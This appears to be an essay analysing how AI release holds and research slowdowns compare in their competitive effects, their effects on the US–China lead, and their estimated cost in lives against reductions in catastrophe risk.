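A fixed waiting period keeps companies in the order in which they finished their models. Requiring a safety test instead could change that order, because a company with better safeguards might pass sooner and win customers from a rival that finished first. That would give companies a commercial reason to work on safeguards.

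### How far ahead the leaders are

In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A nine-week delay could therefore equal most of one US company's lead over another, but only about a sixth to a third of the US lead over China.

Other estimates of the national lead are similar. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models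 could end up as much as nine months behind.

Open-weight models are easier to compare because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they took to match the earlier scores of proprietary models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The same Kimi model looks further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It scores 162, which GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded on 23 April, six months before Kimi's release, according to a reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, using the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

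Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models trail closed models by an average of about 4.4 months. In the report's September edition, the time horizons of open models doubled every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's November estimate of the doubling time for the best public models was 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would slowly fall further behind.

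All of these measurements use public models, so a launch delay makes the lead look smaller than it is. If the first proprietary model to reach Kimi's score had come out nine weeks later, Kimi would have seemed 30 days behind instead of 93, even though research progress would have been the same. METR found that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. The real American lead is therefore probably longer than the public comparisons suggest, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good models.

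### Launching second

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own later account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. By the time Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot.

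Anthropic recovered by a different route. Coding and agents drove its annualized revenue above $65 billion by August 2026 (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Waiting evidently didn't ruin the company, but it may have lost Anthropic the consumer market, though nobody can know how an earlier Claude would have sold. The wait also lasted close to a year, far longer than any of the holds in 2026, and it came before there was an established product for customers to keep using.

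Restraint can also help a company compete. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, but that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He thinks this influence is greatest when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

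No published figures on usage, revenue or rankings seem to isolate how the 2026 holds affected the market. Cloutier and colleagues described the two months to late August as a breakout period for open models, and it began around the time when Fable 5 was offline and the public was waiting for GPT-5.6. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. The timing suggests the holds may have helped open models, but strong, cheap new ones were arriving in the same months, so customers had good reason to switch without any hold. Mozilla lists one that scored two points below Fable 5 on a widely used index at 30% of the price.

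The Fable shutdown was sudden, which makes it look like the best natural experiment, but it came three days after launch, before many customers could have come to depend on the model. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's older models, and OpenAI was holding back its own new model for part of the time. A convincing study would need daily records from customers who already used several suppliers, to see where they moved their work on 12 June and how much of it they moved back in July.

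### Why a rule for everyone costs each company less

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint, models two companies that are each deciding when to release. A model improves with time, but whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, *α*, and keeps it. Let *π*(*t*) be the present value of releasing at time *t* for a company with the whole market to itself, and let *T* be the date that makes this value highest. A company will rush to release first as soon as

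*α* × *π*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *α*) × *π*(*T*).

A company rushes once a large share of the market for an unfinished model is worth as much as a small share for a finished one. Even a modest advantage from being first can cause a large rush. In Qi's example, a model's quality after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), where 1 is perfect. If money a year from now is worth about 10% less than money today, a company without rivals releases after 2.4 years, at a quality of 0.91. If there are rivals and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months, at a quality of 0.51.

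The preprint concludes that both companies release at the earlier date, but this contradicts its own assumptions. A company that released at the same time as its rival would get half the market with an unfinished model, and would do better to wait and take 40% with a finished one. The assumptions still imply that one company releases early.

A strict enough quality standard that binds both companies removes the race. If neither may release before the 2.4-year point, both release then and each gets half the market. If only one company waited until then, it would get only 40%.

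Qi claims that a mandatory wait after a model is finished makes things worse, because companies will declare their models finished earlier and submit inferior ones. This doesn't follow from Qi's mathematical model. The wait postpones both companies' income by the same amount, so both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and the decision stays the same. The companies would finish their models when they would have without the wait, and customers would get the same models later.

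Two of Qi's assumptions limit what the rest of the analysis can show about the models held back in 2026. Qi assumes that a better model is a safer one, but Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because its abilities made it dangerous. Qi also assumes that the first company to release keeps its advantage permanently. That fits consumer chatbots better than business software, where customers can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code.

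The worry about rivals is real, though. According to Qi, Anthropic dropped a commitment in February 2026 to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. In November, the company still delayed its next training run alone. The delay may have put it at less of a disadvantage than usual, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, according to Parrack.

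Companies might also limit their losses without a law. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan in which, if there is no global pause, the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. If two of them were two months ahead of everyone else, both could spend two months on safety without losing their place. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one company that resumes training if nobody follows. Its researchers would work on alignment and products in the meantime, and its losses would be limited. Irving warns that conditional promises are hard to keep, because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped. Both plans concern pauses in training, which give up capability as well as sales.

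### What rivals can copy

Once a model is launched, rivals can learn from it. They can distill it by collecting its answers, without breaking into anything, according to Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. Anthropic said in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by distilling models without permission, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

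The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. This suggests that without new American work to copy, Chinese companies would move at roughly one-third to two-thirds of the American pace. If these informal estimates are even roughly right, holding back a model denies competitors valuable work to copy.

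A nine-week hold can delay copying by at most nine weeks, because rivals can collect the model's answers just as quickly once it is public. The hold would also leave rivals no further behind the public models, which customers compare with the rivals' own.

Labs have ways to prevent copying without delaying a release. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder, and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. This fits Ahmed's report, although export controls on chips could have the same effect. A delay adds less protection the better the defenses against distillation work.

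Holding back a release won't prevent someone from stealing the model's weights, and neither will better defenses against distillation. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a security startup, got into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a government's hackers could easily do the same. If a company postpones training instead, it can improve its security before there are new weights to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks slower progress combined with a rapid push to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI surpasses humans.

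### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, argues that America's real advantage over China is computing power, not its few months' lead in research. He estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power as China and a lead of several years in it.

He reasons that as AI does more of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates the American company would work about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead, match China's research with a fraction of its own chips, and use the rest for safety and security. Slowing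 down might cause little overall delay if it prevented accidents like those that interrupted OpenAI's work.

Other estimates of the ratio are somewhat lower. Wang puts it at about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the United States has 77% of the world's AI computing power and China has 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to one.

Parrack's figures also give a rough limit on how far American companies could slow down. In those figures, 3.5 times the computing power gives 1.9 times the research speed, so speed rises with about the square root of computing power. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 66% of its computing power on capability research. If a Chinese rival spends the same share, a US company could cut its own to about 19% and still match the rival's pace. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean suggest, the rival would be about 12% faster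 and would gain a little over a month each year. A six-month lead could last several years at that rate, assuming that chips, copying and theft don't change it.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool all its chips in a single project while American companies stay divided. A US company would then need more than a ninth of the American total to have more chips than the Chinese project. The largest companies today seem able to reach that share, but the nine-to-one ratio would be much less reassuring.

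Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. If a US company's advantage in computing power over its Chinese counterpart fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, its advantage in speed would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.4 times, and it could safely slow down by less. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the American lead also depends largely on whether the government closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation.

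The last of the three objections, and the hardest to answer with more chips, is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if China came close. They could quickly move chips from serving customers back to research, but a large training run takes weeks or months, and the government would first have to notice the problem. A Chinese company that kept its best model in-house would give little warning.

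### Customers abroad

Parrack argues for slowing research while companies continue to release the models they have, and his argument depends partly on those releases. With nine times China's chips, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, in business or in defense, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running models. If three US companies each matched it separately, the figure would be 15. A launch delay keeps the newest model off most of those chips.

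A delay also gives foreign customers a reason to choose another supplier. RAND argued in 2025 that China's shortage of chips limits its ability to sell AI services to other countries. Open weights get around part of this limit, because the customer or a cloud company supplies the chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American infrastructure as a platform on which those models spread. If a foreign company switches from Claude to Kimi, Nvidia may still make money, but the American model developer doesn't. An essay in Lawfare likewise argues that the United States can't capture most of AI's economic gains by keeping its best models for itself.

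How the delay happens probably matters more to these customers than a few weeks of waiting. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a European company that hadn't been invited to use it lost nothing it relied on. The order against Fable 5 took away a model that customers had started to use, because of their nationality. A company that has seen this happen once has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, even after access returns.

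## What the distinction does to estimates of lives lost

People can use another model during a delay, so an estimate of the lives lost should exclude anyone that model would have saved. The estimate then depends mainly on whether the delay affects only one model or all later models as well.

### Two formulas

Suppose a company launches one model late and all its later models on time. Let *b* be the extra lives the new model would save each year compared with what people use in the meantime, *a* the share of that benefit that would have started at launch, and *d* the delay in years. The delay costs about

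*b* × *a* × *d*

lives, and the loss ends soon after the model comes out.

Now suppose research itself falls behind, so that all future benefits arrive *s* years late. AI saves few lives at first and more as it improves, until it eventually saves *B* a year. This delay costs about

*B* × *s*

lives. It doesn't matter how quickly the benefits grow. Imagine two worlds, one of them six weeks behind the other. At any date, the slower world has had everything the faster one has had except the latest six weeks. The number of lives it has lost is the number that the faster world saved in those six weeks. Once AI has reached its full benefit, that is six weeks' worth of *B*. Gieringer reasoned in the same way about drugs when he gave each year the previous year's death rate.

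This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference in scale. AI eventually saves 1,000,000 lives a year. The next model would save 10,000 more lives a year than current ones, and 20% of that benefit would start at launch. If the company launches this model six weeks (0.115 years) late, about 230 more people die. If all of AI's benefits arrive six weeks late, about 115,000 more people die. If research runs at 90% of its normal speed for two years, it makes 1.8 years of progress, and the resulting 0.2-year delay leads to 200,000 more deaths.

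The 20% figure makes little difference to the comparison. Even if everyone adopted the model on launch day, the late launch would lead to about 1,150 deaths, or 1% of the deaths from the full shift.

A tiny effect on research can therefore cause more deaths than the late launch itself. In this example, the two are equal if only 0.2% of the six weeks (about two hours) becomes a permanent delay in capability progress. A permanent delay of a whole day causes about 2,700 deaths. A nine-week hold probably shifts the frontier by only a few days, and could move it forward or back. If the hold set the frontier back permanently by one day, it would cause about 3,100 deaths, compared with 350 from the late launch alone. If it moved the frontier forward by a day, it would save about 2,400 lives on net. It is therefore impossible to tell from these numbers whether one short hold would cause a net loss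 of life.

Researchers may also make up some of the lost time. If a company catches up while AI still saves few lives, the delay does very little harm, because most of the loss from a shift comes after the benefits have grown large.

The estimate of 115,000 gives equal weight to lives saved today and lives saved decades from now. Discounting future lives by 3% a year would reduce it to about 64,000 if AI's full benefit arrived all at once in 20 years. Percentage estimates depend even more on the period chosen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests a policy in which a company puts all its computing power into safety research before developing stronger models. Under this policy, customers lose the entire value of the company's services when losses are measured over two years, but only 13% over five.

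Realistic values of *b* are hard to find, and evidence about patients is easy to mistake for evidence about launches. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, warns that people will die if safety improvements powered by AI are delayed. He cites a study in which an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17%, and a 12-week delay raised it by 26%. Those figures are for how long each patient waits for surgery. Suppose an AI system would let hospitals operate eight weeks sooner on 1,000 women a week, cutting their risk of death from 11.7% to 10%. Launching it one week late would lead to 17 more deaths, and launching it eight weeks late would lead to 136. A longer launch delay means more women miss out, but the increase in each woman's risk is still 17%.

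### One late launch or every launch

A law might delay every model's release by six weeks. This example assumes that AI reaches its full benefit through 100 models, each of which saves another 10,000 lives a year. If the delay postpones 20% of each model's benefit, 230 lives are lost per model and about 23,000 in total. If it postpones the whole benefit, the total is 115,000, the same as if research were delayed by six weeks.

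If a law delays every model release by six weeks and no company slows its research, the frontier is where it would have been without the law. But the public always has the AI of six weeks ago, so it gets every benefit six weeks late. Supporters of such a law can't answer the invisible-graveyard argument just by calling the law a release delay.

This helps the critics of an FDA for AI. The essay in Out of Control opposes a permanent approval requirement, which would delay one model after another, so it can claim a large death toll without showing that a late launch slows research. It would still have to show how long each approval would take and how much of the benefit would be delayed until then.

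A permanent hold is easier to undo than slower research, though. When the government repeals it, companies can release their best models that day, and the public catches up. Suppose the six-week rule lasts three years, during which AI would otherwise have gone from saving no lives to saving 60,000 a year. At most about 6,900 more people would die because of the rule, plus any who die while the public adopts the newly released models. Three years of slower research would leave AI less capable even after the repeal, unless companies made up the lost time.

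Slower research also puts the public further behind the longer it lasts. At 90% speed, progress falls another tenth of a year behind every year, so ten years at that speed would add up to a one-year delay and a million lives lost. A waiting period on internal use is more like slower research than like a six-week hold, because its losses compound.

### How much risk a delay has to remove

A delay can also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. A delay breaks even when

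reduction in risk = lives lost to the delay / 8 billion.

| Delay in the invented example | Lives lost | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One launch six weeks late | 230 | 1 in 35 million |
| Every launch six weeks late, 20% of the benefit waits | 23,000 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Every launch six weeks late, all of the benefit waits | 115,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Research six weeks late for good | 115,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
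| Research at 90% speed for two years | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Research at 90% speed for ten years | 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

A release hold could save as many lives as it loses without preventing a catastrophe, for example by stopping hospital cyberattacks that would have killed 230 people. But if Lifland is right that a wide gap between internal and public models is dangerous, a hold might raise the risk of catastrophe. An increase of 1 in 35 million would double the expected deaths from the hold.

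The reductions in the table are small partly because saving a million lives a year is a modest benefit compared with what some people expect. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points, and a six-week delay by 0.09. Bostrom's model requires about 2 points a year in his central example, mainly because he converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the real rate.

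The slowdown of many years that Lifland thinks necessary would mean far more lives lost. On this most optimistic view of medicine, a five-year slowdown would mean about 310 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by about 4 percentage points to make up for them. That is a large reduction for someone who puts the risk at 5%, but small next to the 75% in the AI Futures Project's worked example.

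Those figures count the deaths of people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would compare the danger from AI with the chance that something else wipes out humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses an example in which the danger of deploying AGI falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Waiting then makes sense until the danger from AGI is down to about 1%, because after that another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. The essay points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, so they will accept more danger. If the 0.1% is replaced with the real death rate of 0.8% a year, they would deploy once the danger fell to about 7%.

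A delay can cost people income too. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, a delay that costs each American $1,000 has to lower the risk of death by another 0.01 percentage points to make up for the lost income. Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

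According to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending on AI risk came out at slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or nothing people did about it worked. Similarly, delay does not justify losing any lives if nobody learns anything useful during the extra time.

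### Computing power from customers or from research

Gan models one company that can take extra computing power for safety research from either customers or capability research. The model covers the period from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives. By the end of the period, better models also make research ten times as fast.

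Like the 18 months, the 75% risk of losing control of AI comes from the AI Futures Project's example. Half of the danger builds up over the months that AI of a given ability is in use, and the other half comes from each gain in ability, however quickly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion, with diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

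The regulator in the model accepts two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

New capabilities arrive late only if the extra computing power comes from research rather than from customers, and even then the delay is shorter than the size of the cut suggests. A company that halves its research share finishes only 4.1 months late, because square-root returns reduce the effect of the cut and the company's total computing power keeps growing.

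If the company uses the same shares throughout, it can take enough computing power from customers to raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% without exceeding the limit on lost services. This lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. The risk falls to 51% if the company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and gradually returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early safety work takes less away from customers because there is less computing power to serve them with and the models are weaker, and what researchers learn makes later development safer. This approach removes a larger share of the risk when the initial risk is much lower, cutting a 5% risk by nearly half, to 2.6%.

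Gan measures customers' losses with an index of services, but the invented example allows a rough estimate of lives lost. Taking the extra 9.8 percentage points from research at a constant rate would delay the end of the period by about 1.2 months. If the eventual benefit is a million lives a year, that delay would lose about 100,000 lives. Taking them from customers would instead lose 11.5% of the lives that AI services save during the 18 months. This would be the smaller loss unless those services already save about 600,000 lives a year or more.

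These figures leave out the effect on risk, which matters far more at the levels Gan assumes. Near the 14.8% solution, taking computing power from research lowers risk 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. If losing control of AI killed everyone, each percentage point of risk would equal 80 million expected deaths. The limit on lost services is therefore hard to defend as a way to save lives, and makes more sense as a guess at what customers would tolerate.

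Within that limit, Gan's answer depends on how many of the research chips can switch to serving customers after the 18 months. If all of them can, finishing late harms customers a great deal, so it is better to take computing power from customers now. If none can, some should come from research too. The best constant rule then cuts research to 40.7%, delays capabilities by up to 1.2 months and lowers the risk to 55%. The answer changes when customers can use about 63.5% of the computing power after the period ends.

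It also changes if research starts with more than about 64% of the computing power, because losing one percentage point then slows research less. Anthropic may already be above that level, judging by its accounts. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes from these figures that the extra safety work should use computing power taken from capability research. The other 73% includes internal use and free users, so the true research share could be below 64%. Still, leaving capability dates unchanged may not be the better option for a company like Anthropic.

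Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research is adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk. Not knowing whether it also makes AI more capable can add 5.9 points if the research chips can later serve customers. Safety research that does make AI more capable delays capabilities less, so the regulator could have chosen a larger share for it.

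### 150,000 deaths a day

*The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, responds to an objection that a moratorium on AI development would take away the hopes of people with terminal illnesses. It puts worldwide deaths at about 150,000 a day and argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of them. AI that can do everything scientists do might provide the equivalent of hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, compared with tens of thousands today. The essay doesn't multiply the daily figure by a length of delay, but a reader could easily do so and get 6.3 million lives lost for a six-week delay.

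That product is *B* × *s*, with *B* at about 55 million lives a year. It assumes that AI capability progress slows and that medical progress is delayed by just as long. This suits the essay's subject, since a moratorium would postpone the AI that does the research. It also suits *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, which relies on faster medical progress. For a six-week hold on one finished model, the product is 6.3 million lives, which would be right only if that model could prevent nearly every death from the day it launched and no existing model could prevent any.

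A cure that AI discovers a year late reaches patients a year late, unless something else, such as a shortage of factories, would have held it up anyway. Commenters under *The costs of caution* object that clinical trials and manufacturing would still take years, but those steps would take years whenever the cure was discovered.

Two other objections would lower *B*. One commenter points out that many people already die of diseases that doctors can cure, because they can't afford treatment. Another thinks that work on specialized medical AI could continue while companies slow down on large language models. If either point halved the number of preventable deaths, the six-week figure would fall to about 3 million.

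The essay favors slowing AI development because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seems too high, despite the hope that faster science might save grandparents in their nineties. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. The essay doesn't estimate how much a year would lower it.
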